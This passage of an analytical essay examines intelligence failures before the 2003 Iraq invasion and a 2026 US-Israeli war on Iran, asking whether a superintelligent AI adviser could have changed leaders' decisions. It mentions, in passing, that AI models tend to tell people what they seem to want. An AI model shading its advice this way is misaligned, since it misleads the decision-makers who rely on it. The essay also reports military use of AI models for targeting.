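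The agencies relied mainly on one man for their claims about the factories on wheels. An Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany falsely told German intelligence that he had helped build trucks for making germ weapons. The Germans passed on about a hundred reports from him, under the code name Curveball, but did not let the Americans question him properly. Satellite photographs showed a wall blocking the route he said the trucks took through one site, and analysts decided that the Iraqis had put it there to deceive them. Several CIA officers came to distrust him. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* cites the commission's report that one of them warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone, and that Tenet answered with something like "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet did not remember any warning. Soon afterwards Colin Powell,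 the secretary of state, presented Curveball's claims about the trucks to the UN Security Council.

The claim about chemical weapons came largely from photographs of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had once used similar trucks when handling chemical weapons. Analysts counted more of them in 2002 and inferred that Iraq was moving its weapons. The commission pointed out that American satellites had begun to photograph the depots much more often that year, so the analysts would have counted more trucks even if nothing had changed at the depots.

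The agencies interpreted these scraps of evidence on the long-held assumption that Saddam was still pursuing and hiding banned weapons. They assumed this because he had used poison gas against Iran in the 1980s, hidden a nuclear programme before 1991 and lied to inspectors afterwards. They wrote that they were "seeing only a portion" of his efforts because he was so good at concealment, so they took even a lack of evidence as a sign that he was hiding weapons. British intelligence reasoned in much the same way. *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017), a review of the findings of Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into Britain's part in the war, highlights a source who described glass spheres filled with poison gas to MI6, the foreign intelligence service. MI6 found him credible even though its officers had noticed how closely the spheres resembled a weapon in the Hollywood film *The Rock*.

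The Robb-Silberman commission found that the White House had not pressed the agencies into these conclusions, though many people think it did. As Time's *No Holds Barred* noted, however, the commission did not examine whether officials had then exaggerated them. Paul Pillar, who coordinated American analysis of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, thinks the commission asked analysts the wrong question. At a public Council on Foreign Relations discussion in 2006, *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, he said that pressure rarely involves arm-twisting, and that drafts that suited the policy got through review more easily because managers did not want to give policymakers unwelcome papers. Rovner (2012), in a policy brief, goes further and blames pressure from policymakers for turning worst-case scenarios into flawed estimates.

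Jervis, who studied the failure for the government, expected to find political pressure but changed his mind (*Why Intelligence Fails*, 2010). The intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed in the weapons. And the American agencies refused to support the claim that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, although officials pressed them much harder on that. This refusal is better evidence than the foreign services' belief, because some of those services got their information from the Americans. Even Pillar said that the judgements about weapons would not have been fundamentally different without any political influence.

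### Less certain, but not the opposite

Jervis's main conclusion is that careful analysts would have been less certain about the weapons but would still have thought that Iraq probably had them. This weakens the case that better analysis would have prevented the war. He says the evidence was good enough to win a civil suit against Saddam, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not, but not to convict him in a criminal trial. He also criticizes the inquiries for treating every wrong conclusion as bad reasoning, when nobody would have complained about the same methods if the weapons had been found.

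A superintelligent adviser could have done somewhat better than Jervis's careful analysts. Jervis faults the agencies for ignoring negative reports, and they had some striking ones. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and told UN inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the banned weapons. In 2002, according to the journalist James Risen, the CIA sent about thirty relatives of Iraqi scientists to ask the scientists about their work. All of the relatives reported that the programmes had been abandoned, but analysts thought the scientists were lying.

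The adviser would also have noticed what Jervis calls the lack of curiosity about Saddam's behaviour. By obstructing inspectors, Saddam was inviting an invasion that would destroy him, which made little sense whether or not he had weapons to hide. Nobody in the agencies suggested that he might have given them up and be hiding the fact, and neither did outside critics of the war or analysts in the Arab world. An adviser that had considered the idea might have put the chance of a chemical or biological stockpile at 60 or 70% instead of 95%, and the chance of an active nuclear programme much lower. These figures are guesses, and even at those odds a president who feared the weapons would still have had good reason to worry.

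### When Bush decided

On 21 November 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, Bush asked his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, to update the plan for a war with Iraq. In July 2002 Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, after a visit that Bush wanted to remove Saddam and that "the intelligence and the facts were being fixed around the policy". Jervis thinks Dearlove meant the supposed links with al-Qaeda, since the American and British agencies agreed about the weapons. In August Vice President Dick Cheney said there was no doubt about the weapons. The American agencies finished their estimate on 1 October. According to an account quoted in *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, on the blog Duck of Minerva, neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read all of it.

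Pillar concluded in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence "to justify a decision already made". He also thought, as the Sun Journal reported, that if the agencies' work as a whole supported any policy, it was avoiding war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paul Pillar on Iraq* (2006) mocked the idea that an official in his position could have corrected the White House. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence* called his charge "only partially plausible", though it accepted that Bush seems to have decided early. Pillar's dates are hard to dispute, but Bush had not invented his view of Saddam. He took office after a decade of intelligence reports that described Iraq as armed and dangerous, and Jervis thinks that only more accurate reports in those years could have changed his mind.

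The historian Melvyn Leffler, who interviewed many of Bush's officials for *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), puts the decision much later, in early 2003. He argues that until then Bush was threatening an invasion to make Saddam flee or give up his weapons. His evidence includes British records from the summer of 2002, when Bush agreed with Blair that there would be no war if Saddam let inspectors in and complied. Leffler attributes the war to Bush's fear after September 2001 that Saddam might give terrorists a weapon, or escape from sanctions and rearm, as well as to American power, which made removing him look possible, and overconfidence, which made it look easy.

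Four reviewers assess Leffler's account in Costigliola, Casler and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-6*. James Lebovic thinks the diplomacy was a ploy to prepare the public for war. Megan Stewart points out that Bush refused to give inspectors more time just when they were making progress. Richard Immerman complains that Leffler comes uncomfortably close to the history Bush's officials would like to read, and a review published by Bunk likewise accuses him of trusting them too much. Frank Costigliola, who introduces the discussion, adds that people who remember feeling fear may also have felt excitement and a sense of mission. Leffler replies that documents from the time confirm what his witnesses told him about their motives.

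Both sides can be partly right, since Bush probably would have accepted a complete surrender by Saddam in 2002 but neither expected one nor prepared for it. Leffler's critics do not contest his most useful finding for the question about advisers, which is that Bush talked with his advisers about how and when to invade Iraq but never asked them whether invading was a good idea.

The threshold calculation shows how an adviser might have affected the decision. Suppose Bush thinks that leaving an armed Saddam alone would do 100 units of harm, and that Saddam is armed with probability p. He invades if 100p is greater than the harm he expects from the war. If he expects the war to do 20 units of harm, he invades whenever p is above 20%, so an adviser who lowers p from 95% to 70% doesn't change his decision. If the adviser instead convinces him that the war will do 80 units of harm but leaves p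 at 95%, he still invades. An adviser who does both stops him, because 70 is less than 80. The numbers are arbitrary, but either the agencies' errors about weapons or the president's optimism about the war may have been enough on its own to lead to the invasion.

### The inspectors find nothing

Two episodes in early 2003 show how Bush and Blair responded when they received accurate information. In November 2002, with an American army gathering on his border, Saddam let the UN inspectors return. By the middle of March they had carried out more than 700 inspections. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspectors, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the documents about African uranium were forgeries. Hans Blix, who led the other inspectors, had found no mobile germ factories,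 and Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit. Blix wanted months more for inspections, but ten days later the Americans advised the inspectors to leave.

The analysts should have learned a good deal from the empty searches. Suppose they start out 90% sure of hidden weapons, which is odds of 9 to 1, and send the inspectors to ten of the likeliest places. If weapons exist and each search would still miss them four times in five, the chance that all ten find nothing is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The odds fall to roughly 1 to 1. After twenty such searches the probability of hidden weapons is below 10%. But analysts who believe that Saddam can hide anything expect empty searches whether or not he has weapons. For them the odds stay at 9 to 1 after any number of searches. (The searches were also not independent, since a fabricator like Curveball could have supplied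 several of the tips. In that case the failures showed mainly that the tips were worthless, which should have worried the analysts just as much.)

Neither country's agencies revised their estimates in those last weeks. Jervis suspects that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew war was coming whatever they wrote, and stopped working seriously on the question. He calls this a conjecture, at least for the British. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) presents a related argument from Joshua Rovner's book on intelligence and politics, that agencies find it hard to reconsider once leaders have drawn them into a public campaign.

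Accurate evidence arrived in time, from people whose job was to gather it, and the invasion still went ahead. This counts heavily against the hope that an adviser who was right about the weapons would have stopped Bush, but it does not settle the matter. Blix had complained in January that Iraq still did not seem to accept that it had to disarm, and he never told the Council that Iraq had no banned weapons. Jervis doubts that any number of inspections could have proved that it had none. He also sees no evidence that American or British leaders cut the inspections short because they expected them to clear Saddam. Blair told the House of Commons that Saddam was "playing the same old games".

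An adviser would probably have recommended waiting until the autumn. Like Kennedy's blockade, waiting would have kept open the option of attacking later, whereas an invasion could not be undone. An investigating adviser could have used the summer to get Iraqi scientists and their families out of the country and question them in safety. But Bush had an army in the desert with hot weather coming, and he doubted he could keep up political support or the pressure on Saddam for another six months. Still, by autumn the case for war would have been much weaker, unless he wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

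### What the agencies foresaw

In the other episode, the agencies sent policymakers two papers in January 2003 on Iraq after Saddam. Pillar, who oversaw the papers, says the agencies wrote them on their own initiative. *Ex-CIA Official Faults Use of Data on Iraq*, a 2006 newspaper report, summarises his account of their contents. The agencies judged that conditions in Iraq did not favour democracy and that Sunni and Shia Muslims would fight for power. Despite Iraq's oil, they expected its economy to need something like the Marshall Plan, the huge American aid programme for Europe after 1945. They also expected Iraqis to resent a foreign army and attack it, including by guerrilla warfare, unless it established security within weeks or months. Jervis adds that the agencies warned, again without being asked, that an invasion might increase support for terrorists.

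Pillar said that almost none of this depended on secret information. The analysts consulted people who knew Iraq's history and politics, so an adviser could have written the papers a year earlier from a good library. Yet Pillar received his first request from a policymaker for any assessment of Iraq a year into the war. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006), that fact alone showed what role intelligence had played in the decision to go to war. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review of the agencies' work that retired officials carried out for the CIA, reached a similar view. It found that policymakers had listened to the agencies' mistaken technical analysis of weapons and largely ignored their accurate political and cultural analysis.

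These papers look slightly more prescient in hindsight than they were. Pillar said they were "not crystal-balling", since the analysts described problems whose severity would depend on what the occupiers did. The Americans then made those problems worse by dissolving the Iraqi army. The papers also came only two months before the invasion, too late to influence a president who had already sent most of the troops. But they were closer to the truth than the officials who talked of a war costing 50 or 60 billion dollars, when most later estimates are in the trillions.

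The October estimate contained another argument against invading that hardly anyone used. The agencies thought Saddam was holding back from terrorist attacks on America to avoid giving it a reason for war. If he believed he was about to lose power, they thought, he would probably use his chemical and biological weapons and might help al-Qaeda attack America with them. Anybody who accepted the estimate's account of the weapons therefore had a reason to fear the invasion. Lebovic asks why Bush's officials worried so little about this, and why they made seizing the weapons such a low priority after invading. Some people conclude that the officials never believed the weapons existed. Jervis disagrees, because the army worked to protect its soldiers against gas and the agencies were astonished by the failure to find any weapons. He suggests that leaders knowingly accepted a greater danger in the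 short run to remove one they feared in the long run.

An adviser would have put that trade-off to Bush directly, perhaps by asking how likely Saddam was to give terrorists a weapon in the next ten years if nobody attacked him, and how likely during an invasion. The agencies had already supplied evidence for an answer, and that evidence did not support going to war.

### Would President Gore have invaded?

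If any president would have gone to war in Bush's place, then advice tailored to Bush's fears and hopes would have missed the real cause. The political scientist Frank Harvey argues in *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011) that Al Gore would also have gone to war if he had won the 2000 election. After September 2001, Harvey argues, no president could have ignored the lack of weapons inspections in Iraq. Gore would have needed a UN resolution to get inspectors back in, and authority from Congress and troops on the border to make Saddam obey it. Saddam would have cooperated too little and too late, as he did with Bush, and Gore would then have had to attack or lose credibility. In reality, moderates in both parties supported each of these steps, and the hawks who wanted to skip the UN lost that argument.

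The political theorist Richard Ned Lebow scoffed at the idea at first but came to take it seriously, though he raised several objections. Harvey (2012) restates and answers them in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*. Lebow doubts that Gore would have used the September attacks as Bush did. He also thinks that the administration's own campaign created the public worry about Iraq, and that politicians' statements are poor evidence of what they would do in office. Harvey replies that Democrats had been describing Saddam's weapons as a serious threat for years, and that nobody can produce statements to the contrary by Gore or his team.

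Elizabeth Saunders, another political scientist, answered him in a journal symposium, which she introduced in a 2013 blog post, and in comments under a post by the international relations scholar Daniel Nexon. She finds it hard to imagine Gore putting Iraq at the top of the agenda, which is different from supporting a president who had done so. At the last step, she argues, Gore could have gathered leaders of both parties behind continued inspections, and voters often forgive a leader who backs down and explains why. He would also have expected to rebuild Iraq after conquering it, and a president who expects that will weigh the burdens of war more carefully than one who plans a quick operation and an early departure.

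Saunders is more convincing than Harvey about the last stage before the war. The inspectors were back and finding nothing, and the structural pressures Harvey describes still left Bush to choose whether to treat this as success or as proof of deceit. Harvey is more convincing about the early stages, because each step looked prudent and together they made retreat embarrassing. Leffler makes the same point when he says Bush's big mistake was to threaten war before working out what it would cost. An adviser would have needed to raise the cost in the summer of 2002, before Bush had staked American credibility on the threat.

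### Saddam as the other principal

The war was a self-inflicted catastrophe for Saddam too. He lost power, his sons and, in 2006, his life over weapons he did not have. An honest adviser in Baghdad could have told him more than one in Washington could have told Bush.

The Iraq Survey Group questioned Saddam Hussein and his officials after their capture. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a part of its report, concludes that he alone set Iraq's strategy, and that he wanted to end UN sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons afterwards. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*, he believed that gas had stopped the Iranians in the 1980s and that the threat of it had kept the Americans out of Baghdad in 1991. He told his FBI interrogator that he had feared Iran more than the United States. So he told the UN, truthfully, that he had no such weapons, but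 behaved in ways that let Iran and his own rebellious subjects doubt it. Some of his generals doubted it too, and several senior officers were shocked when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons to use against the Americans.

He also misread the Americans. Sanctions were crumbling by 2000, and he seemed to be winning. According to Duelfer's report, quoted by The Independent, he understood how the September 2001 attacks had changed his position only after Bush named Iraq as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. By the time he let the inspectors return, it was "far too late". Even then he expected at most a few days of bombing, as in 1998, and he counted on France and Russia to prevent anything worse. The journalist Steve Coll, who used Saddam's tape recordings for *The Achilles Trap* (2024), adds that Saddam thought the CIA knew everything. He therefore assumed that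 the Americans knew he had no weapons and were using the accusation as a pretext, in which case he had nothing to gain by proving his innocence.

Saddam's aides did not correct him. The survey group found that he discouraged even loyal dissent. Officials remembered his health minister, who was asked for frank advice during the war with Iran and suggested that Saddam step aside for a while. Saddam had him killed, and the minister's widow received the body in pieces. A historical study for the American military retold the story. Gideon Rose, who chaired Pillar's discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared it with Washington, where most dissenters had also kept quiet although they risked only their bosses' displeasure.

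A superintelligent adviser could have told Saddam by October 2001 that the Americans were frightened enough to invade, that the CIA believed he had weapons of mass destruction, and that France could not protect him. It could have urged him to invite the inspectors back immediately and hand over his scientists and any surviving records of the weapons' destruction in 1991. Bush's speeches and American troop movements supported most of this, and Saddam badly wanted to survive. He might not have believed the adviser, whose advice contradicted thirty years of experience in which his judgement had kept him alive. He might also have feared an Iranian attack more than an American one, but the adviser could have pointed out that Iran was unlikely to invade a country full of UN inspectors with an American fleet nearby.

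It is unclear whether full cooperation would have saved Saddam. Jervis notes that neither the Americans nor the British tried to assure him that he could stay in power if he disarmed, and a threat works only if its target believes that complying will spare him. Saddam could not give a convincing assurance either. Even if he had proved in 2002 that he had no weapons, the Americans would still have had to consider what he might do in 2008, with the sanctions gone and oil money coming in. Nothing would have forced him to keep a promise never to rearm, a problem that bargaining theorists count among the main causes of war. David Lake applied this explanation to Iraq in 2011, and Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro developed it in 2014 by adding that the Americans could not reliably see whether he was rearming. The survey group's findings support their argument, because Saddam did hope to rearm,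 and an honest adviser to Bush would have had to tell him so.

The argument explains why the Americans distrusted Saddam better than it explains why they invaded in March 2003. Even by the agencies' mistaken estimates, an Iraqi bomb was years away, and permanent inspectors in Iraq would have given warning whether or not Saddam could be trusted. He might have expelled them again as sanctions weakened and the world lost interest, but that would have given the Americans a clear sign, and they could have attacked with more allies than they had in 2003. Saddam would probably have survived if he had taken the adviser's advice in the autumn of 2001, before any troops had moved, but by February 2003 he might have had to choose between exile and war.

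### Bush, Blair and Congress

Congress would have been the easiest of the three to move. On 11 October 2002 the Senate voted 77 to 23 to authorise force. Under the Senate's rules, 41 votes could have blocked the resolution, so opponents were 18 short. Of the 50 Democrats, 29 voted for it. Many of those 29 were reluctant, and Jervis doubts that they would have supported the war if they had not believed Iraq had the weapons. The full estimate was kept in a guarded room, and aides later said that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, read it and voted no, although he already thought that Iraq was a distraction from al-Qaeda. An adviser who gave every senator one page on the dissents and another forecasting the occupation might well have changed 18 votes. But an election was four weeks away, and some senators worried more about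 looking weak than about being wrong.

Tony Blair shared much of Bush's view of Saddam and had supported using force for humanitarian reasons longer than Bush had. He also thought Britain had to stand beside America to influence it. In July 2002 he wrote to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." Chilcot's inquiry questioned this reasoning, because the two countries had disagreed over wars before without wrecking their alliance. Blair worried about the lack of planning for the occupation but never made sending British troops conditional on a better plan, which Jervis calls a lost opportunity. An adviser could have shown him how much Bush needed British support, which mattered less for its soldiers than for its effect on American opinion. If Blair had demanded six more months of inspections and a serious plan for Iraq, he might have delayed the war. Bush could still have gone in alone, but Blair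 would at least have had a reason to stay out.

Most of the evidence suggests that better intelligence about the weapons would not have stopped Bush from invading. He said afterwards that he would have invaded anyway. Jervis warns that nobody can know this about himself, and that Bush could hardly have said anything else without admitting that the war was unnecessary, but he thinks Bush was essentially right. The inspectors' reports also support this view. We know much less about how Bush would have responded to a convincing forecast of the occupation, because nobody he trusted gave him one and he did not ask for one. He assumed that Iraqis would welcome freedom and that the rest would follow. That was a factual mistake, and a president who wanted above all to make Americans safer had strong reason to care about it.

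The five conditions held unevenly. Nobody could have known for certain that the weapons did not exist, but an adviser could have shown how thin the evidence was. The trouble after the invasion was easier to foresee. Bush heard neither point made forcefully, and he would have found it easier to believe that Iraqis would fight each other than that Saddam was telling the truth. Control was hardly in doubt, since Bush could have called off the invasion until the night it began. Preference is again the least certain condition. If Bush mainly feared another attack on America, an adviser who showed him in the summer of 2002 that war would increase that danger would have had perhaps an even chance of stopping him. If he mainly wanted Saddam gone, the same advice would have led to a better-planned invasion with more troops. By February 2003, with an army in Kuwait and his word at stake, he would probably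 have accepted the adviser's forecast of the occupation and still gone to war, with the adviser helping him run the occupation.

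## The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. President Donald Trump said the war would be over within six weeks. More than nine months later, Iran was still attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas in peacetime. American intelligence agencies had foreseen this danger, as they had the trouble in occupied Iraq. This time, by most accounts, the president asked for their view and heard it before ordering the attack.

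This is also the only one of the seven decisions made when capable AI models existed. The American military used them to fight the war, but no published account shows that anyone asked one whether to start it.

### The case for attacking

The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), first published in The New York Times, describes how Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, made his case for attacking Iran at the White House on 11 February. The Israelis said that bombing could destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks and leave the government too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, and that it could also help Iranians overthrow the government. Netanyahu admitted there were risks but thought waiting was riskier, because Iran could build missiles faster and more cheaply than America could build interceptors. Trump responded to the presentation by saying,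 "Sounds good to me."

American analysts spent the night checking this. They thought that the two countries could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's forces, but that a popular uprising and a new secular government were fantasies. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told Trump the next day that the plans for regime change were "farcical". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Israelis habitually oversold their plans. Trump answered that regime change would be "their problem" and stayed interested in the rest.

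Some of Trump's aides also favoured an attack. According to Ynetnews' *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), they told him that Iran was at its weakest in decades and that he had a rare chance to dismantle its nuclear programme. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, argued that America would have to deal with Iran eventually and might as well do it now.

### The case for waiting

Days before the attack, Trump called Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, to the Oval Office and asked whether a full-scale assault was wise, The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 August, citing unnamed people familiar with the conversation. She warned that killing Khamenei could bring in a harder-line government keener on nuclear weapons, and that Iran might attack American forces and allies across the region, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the report, *Gabbard warned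 Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*. She also warned that Iran "would rush to close" the Strait of Hormuz, in the Journal's words, which Political Wire quotes in *The Warnings That Came Before the Iran War* (2026).

By August the war was unpopular and Gabbard had left office, so officials had reasons to show that they had foreseen trouble. *Tulsi Gabbard won't say whether she warned Trump* (Tucker, Klepper and Groves, 2026) reported that in March she refused to tell senators what she had advised. But her reported warning about Iran's leadership fits an assessment that the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under her office, finished about a week before the war. The council thought that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring down the government, even if Khamenei died. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Intel report warns large-scale war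 'unlikely' to oust Iran's regime* (2026) reported this on 7 March, before anyone could know how the war would go. The White House would not say whether Trump had seen the assessment.

Vice President JD Vance argued for negotiation. He said that sanctions had already hurt Iran's economy, that a deal would cost less than a war, and that failed talks would give Trump more legitimacy if he attacked later. But he sometimes favoured force. In January he supported strikes to punish Iran for killing protesters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 18 February he told Trump that if America was going to hit Iran it should "go big and go fast". Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues write in *All the President's men* that Trump had been leaning towards a small strike first and that Vance's argument seemed to sway him.

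Vance may therefore have helped enlarge a war he opposed. According to the later New York Times account, he wanted no strikes at all and pressed for overwhelming force only once Trump seemed set on a large campaign. A loyal AI adviser could do the same, since good advice on how to fight can make fighting look more attractive.

Caine warned that a large campaign could kill many Americans and would use up scarce interceptors, and that the strait would be very hard to secure. He never told Trump not to attack, because he thought his job was to present options and risks. He also mentioned that America had an almost unlimited supply of cheap precision bombs, and Trump seemed to think this made up for the shortage of interceptors. That may be why Caine sounds like a sceptic in some accounts, while the Journal reports that he and Hegseth repeatedly said they could manage any complications.

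At the last meeting, on 26 February, Vance told Trump that the war was a bad idea but that he would support it. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said they should not attack to change the regime but could destroy the missile programme. The White House had kept the group so small that Gabbard was absent, as were the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to handle an oil shock. Trump gave the order the next afternoon.

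### The administration's account

Trump said that he attacked because the talks had failed. He told The New York Times that near the end he realised the Iranians "weren't going to get there". American negotiators had offered Iran free nuclear fuel if it stopped enriching uranium, and Iran had refused. The negotiators told Trump that they could probably reach some agreement, but that it would take months.

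The White House said it aimed to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, stop it from arming its allies and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. When a senior counterterrorism official resigned in March, saying that Iran had posed no imminent threat, Ratcliffe told senators that the intelligence showed the opposite. Mazzetti and colleagues call some of the administration's claims about an imminent threat false. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026) reports that a spokeswoman said that Trump had known Iran would try to block the strait and that the whole administration was prepared.

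### Did he ignore the warnings?

Some outlets, including The Express Tribune in *Trump ignored top-level warnings before launching Iran war* (2026), summed up the Journal's report by saying that Trump ignored warnings. *The Oval Office Warnings Before the Iran War* (2026), from the little-known fact-checking site Crosscheck, calls that summary misleading. It argues that Trump heard competing advice from senior officials and sided with the more aggressive camp.

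Crosscheck is right that Trump listened. According to an earlier Journal report, cited by Raw Story, Caine told him in several briefings that Iran might close the strait. Trump acknowledged the risk and said Iran would probably give in first.

But the two camps disagreed less than the phrase "competing advice" suggests. Only the Israelis said that Iran would be too weak to close the strait. Participants in years of American war games had concluded that Iran would close it in response to a major attack, and Hegseth, who gave an assurance that the military could manage complications, did not deny that there would be some. No American agency is known to have shared the Israelis' confidence in an uprising. So Trump accepted that the danger was real but trusted his own judgement, against most of his government's analysis, that the war would end before the danger mattered.

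Trump had some grounds for confidence. Iran had not closed the strait after American bombers hit its nuclear sites in June 2025, and in January American commandos had captured Venezuela's president without losing anyone. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked him how he knew a war would turn out all right, Trump said, "Because it always is." But his successes had come under different conditions, as had the hundreds of safe shutdowns that reassured Soviet reactor managers.

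The CIA may have made it easier for officials to be optimistic, because it described several possible outcomes of killing Khamenei but could not say with confidence which would follow. A harder-line cleric might replace him, Iranians might revolt, or pragmatic officers of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, might take over and cooperate with America. Mazzetti and colleagues report that several senior officials seized on this last possibility. Japanese officers were able to read their economists' reports just as selectively in 1941.

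### The war up to December 2026

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and within days shipping through the strait had almost stopped. On 8 March Iran's clerics chose Mojtaba Khamenei to succeed his father. His views are reportedly even more hard-line than his father's (Price and Jalonick 2026, *U.S. intel assessment*).

After a ceasefire in April, talks failed and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. An interim deal took effect on 18 June, and tankers began to move again, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026). The deal soon broke down. Iran attacked more ships, and the United States reimposed the blockade on 15 July, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran's attacks on ships* (2026). The deadline for nuclear talks passed in August without a settlement. By then the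 war had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members. In November Trump's party lost control of Congress, partly because of the war's effect on prices.

On 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The American military said it had guided more than 4,000 merchant ships out of the Gulf in recent months. Trump called his blockade "the best Blockade in Naval history" and saw no need for a deal, but also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

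### De Waal's test

In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal, a researcher on war and famine at Tufts University, describes asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a 2,000-word memo to Trump from his national security adviser. Claude was to use only public material dated up to 26 February and to set out the scenarios and risks of joining an Israeli attack that began by killing Iran's supreme leader. Claude wrote the memo in about four minutes.

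| Scenario in the memo | Probability | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid political collapse in Iran | 10–15% | The government survived |
| Prolonged regional war | 40–50% | Fighting had spread to the Gulf, Lebanon and Yemen, with pauses |
| Stalemate and hard-line consolidation | 35–45% | Mojtaba Khamenei was in power, with no settlement |
| Deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guard | "Speculative", which de Waal reads as near zero | No such deal |

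The memo predicted that Iran would close the strait immediately and strike American and Gulf facilities. Even its optimistic scenario began with a crisis in the strait. It also described the deal with Guard officers that had attracted Trump's aides as unpromising.

This was a good memo, but it is weak evidence that Claude would have advised Trump well. De Waal ran the test after the war had begun. He checked that every source in the memo dated from 26 February or earlier, but later news could have influenced the text without appearing among its sources. He also asked for risks and not for benefits or the dangers of waiting, and AI models tend to give people the kind of answer they seem to want. Hegseth could have asked for the best case for attacking and might have got an equally fluent memo.

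De Waal also produced only one memo, and one war can hardly test its probabilities. A forecaster who gave Iran's government an 85% chance of surviving did better than one who gave it 50%, but only by a factor of 1.7. The outcome fits both of the memo's middle scenarios, and the forecast about the strait matched what American war-gamers had expected for years.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, ran a stricter test on leading models whose training had ended before the war. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models only news published up to each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The models often reasoned from incentives and material limits rather than political rhetoric, and some predicted escalation before the fighting began. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on the intentions of several governments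 at once. At first they tended to predict that the conflict would stay contained, but they shifted towards predicting a longer war as more news came in. Present models could therefore make some of the same optimistic forecasts as Trump, though the study did not ask them whether to attack.

### AI for operations or for strategy

The military used AI heavily once it had its orders. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar signals and other data into one picture of the battlefield. With Claude built in, the system could rank targets, and it also suggested which unit should strike each one and with what weapon. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*, the Pentagon's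 AI chief said in a sworn statement that Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI, also helped with the strikes.

Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude for intelligence, targeting and "simulating battle scenarios", a phrase that *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes from the Journal. That phrase is the closest these reports come to describing strategy. A simulated battle might show how a strike would go, but not whether a government would surrender after it. Trump himself probably did not consult Claude, because hours before the attack he had ordered federal agencies to stop using it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use it for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

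The AI critic Gary Marcus concludes that AI helped with operations but was poor at strategy (Marcus, *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*). He starts from a diplomat's remark that America presumably used AI in its strategy. If it didn't, the strategic mistakes are not evidence of how good AI is at strategy.

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. American intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. Officials blamed human error, and it is unclear whether AI played any part. A file-bound adviser could have made the same mistake by relying on those maps, whereas an investigating adviser would have asked for a recent photograph.

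### What a superintelligent adviser could have added

Trump already knew that Iran might try to close the Strait of Hormuz. An adviser could have told him more about how Iran would do it and how long it could keep the strait closed. Rubio had called closing it "economic suicide" for Iran, and the Pentagon had planned mainly for mines, which would have blocked Iran's own tankers too. Iran instead relied mostly on missiles and cheap drones launched from the shore, and for weeks it let ships carrying its own oil through. An adviser working only from files could have foreseen this, because Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen had attacked selected ships in the Red Sea with the same weapons since 2023. In mid-February the Revolutionary Guard had also held an exercise called "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz".

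It could also have explained why June 2025 was a poor guide. Iran's leaders held back then because they might have lost power if they had closed the strait. That reason for restraint disappeared when the attackers killed Khamenei and called for the government's fall. American analysts had made the same argument about Saddam Hussein in 2002.

Most of all, it could have shown Trump how much depended on his belief that Iran would give in. Suppose Iran has a 70% chance of disrupting the strait for more than a month if it fights on. If the chance of a quick surrender is 80%, the overall risk of a long disruption is 14%. If the chance of surrender is 15%, the top of the memo's range for a collapse, the risk is about 60%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the argument was about Iran's government, on which the agencies had better evidence than Trump did.

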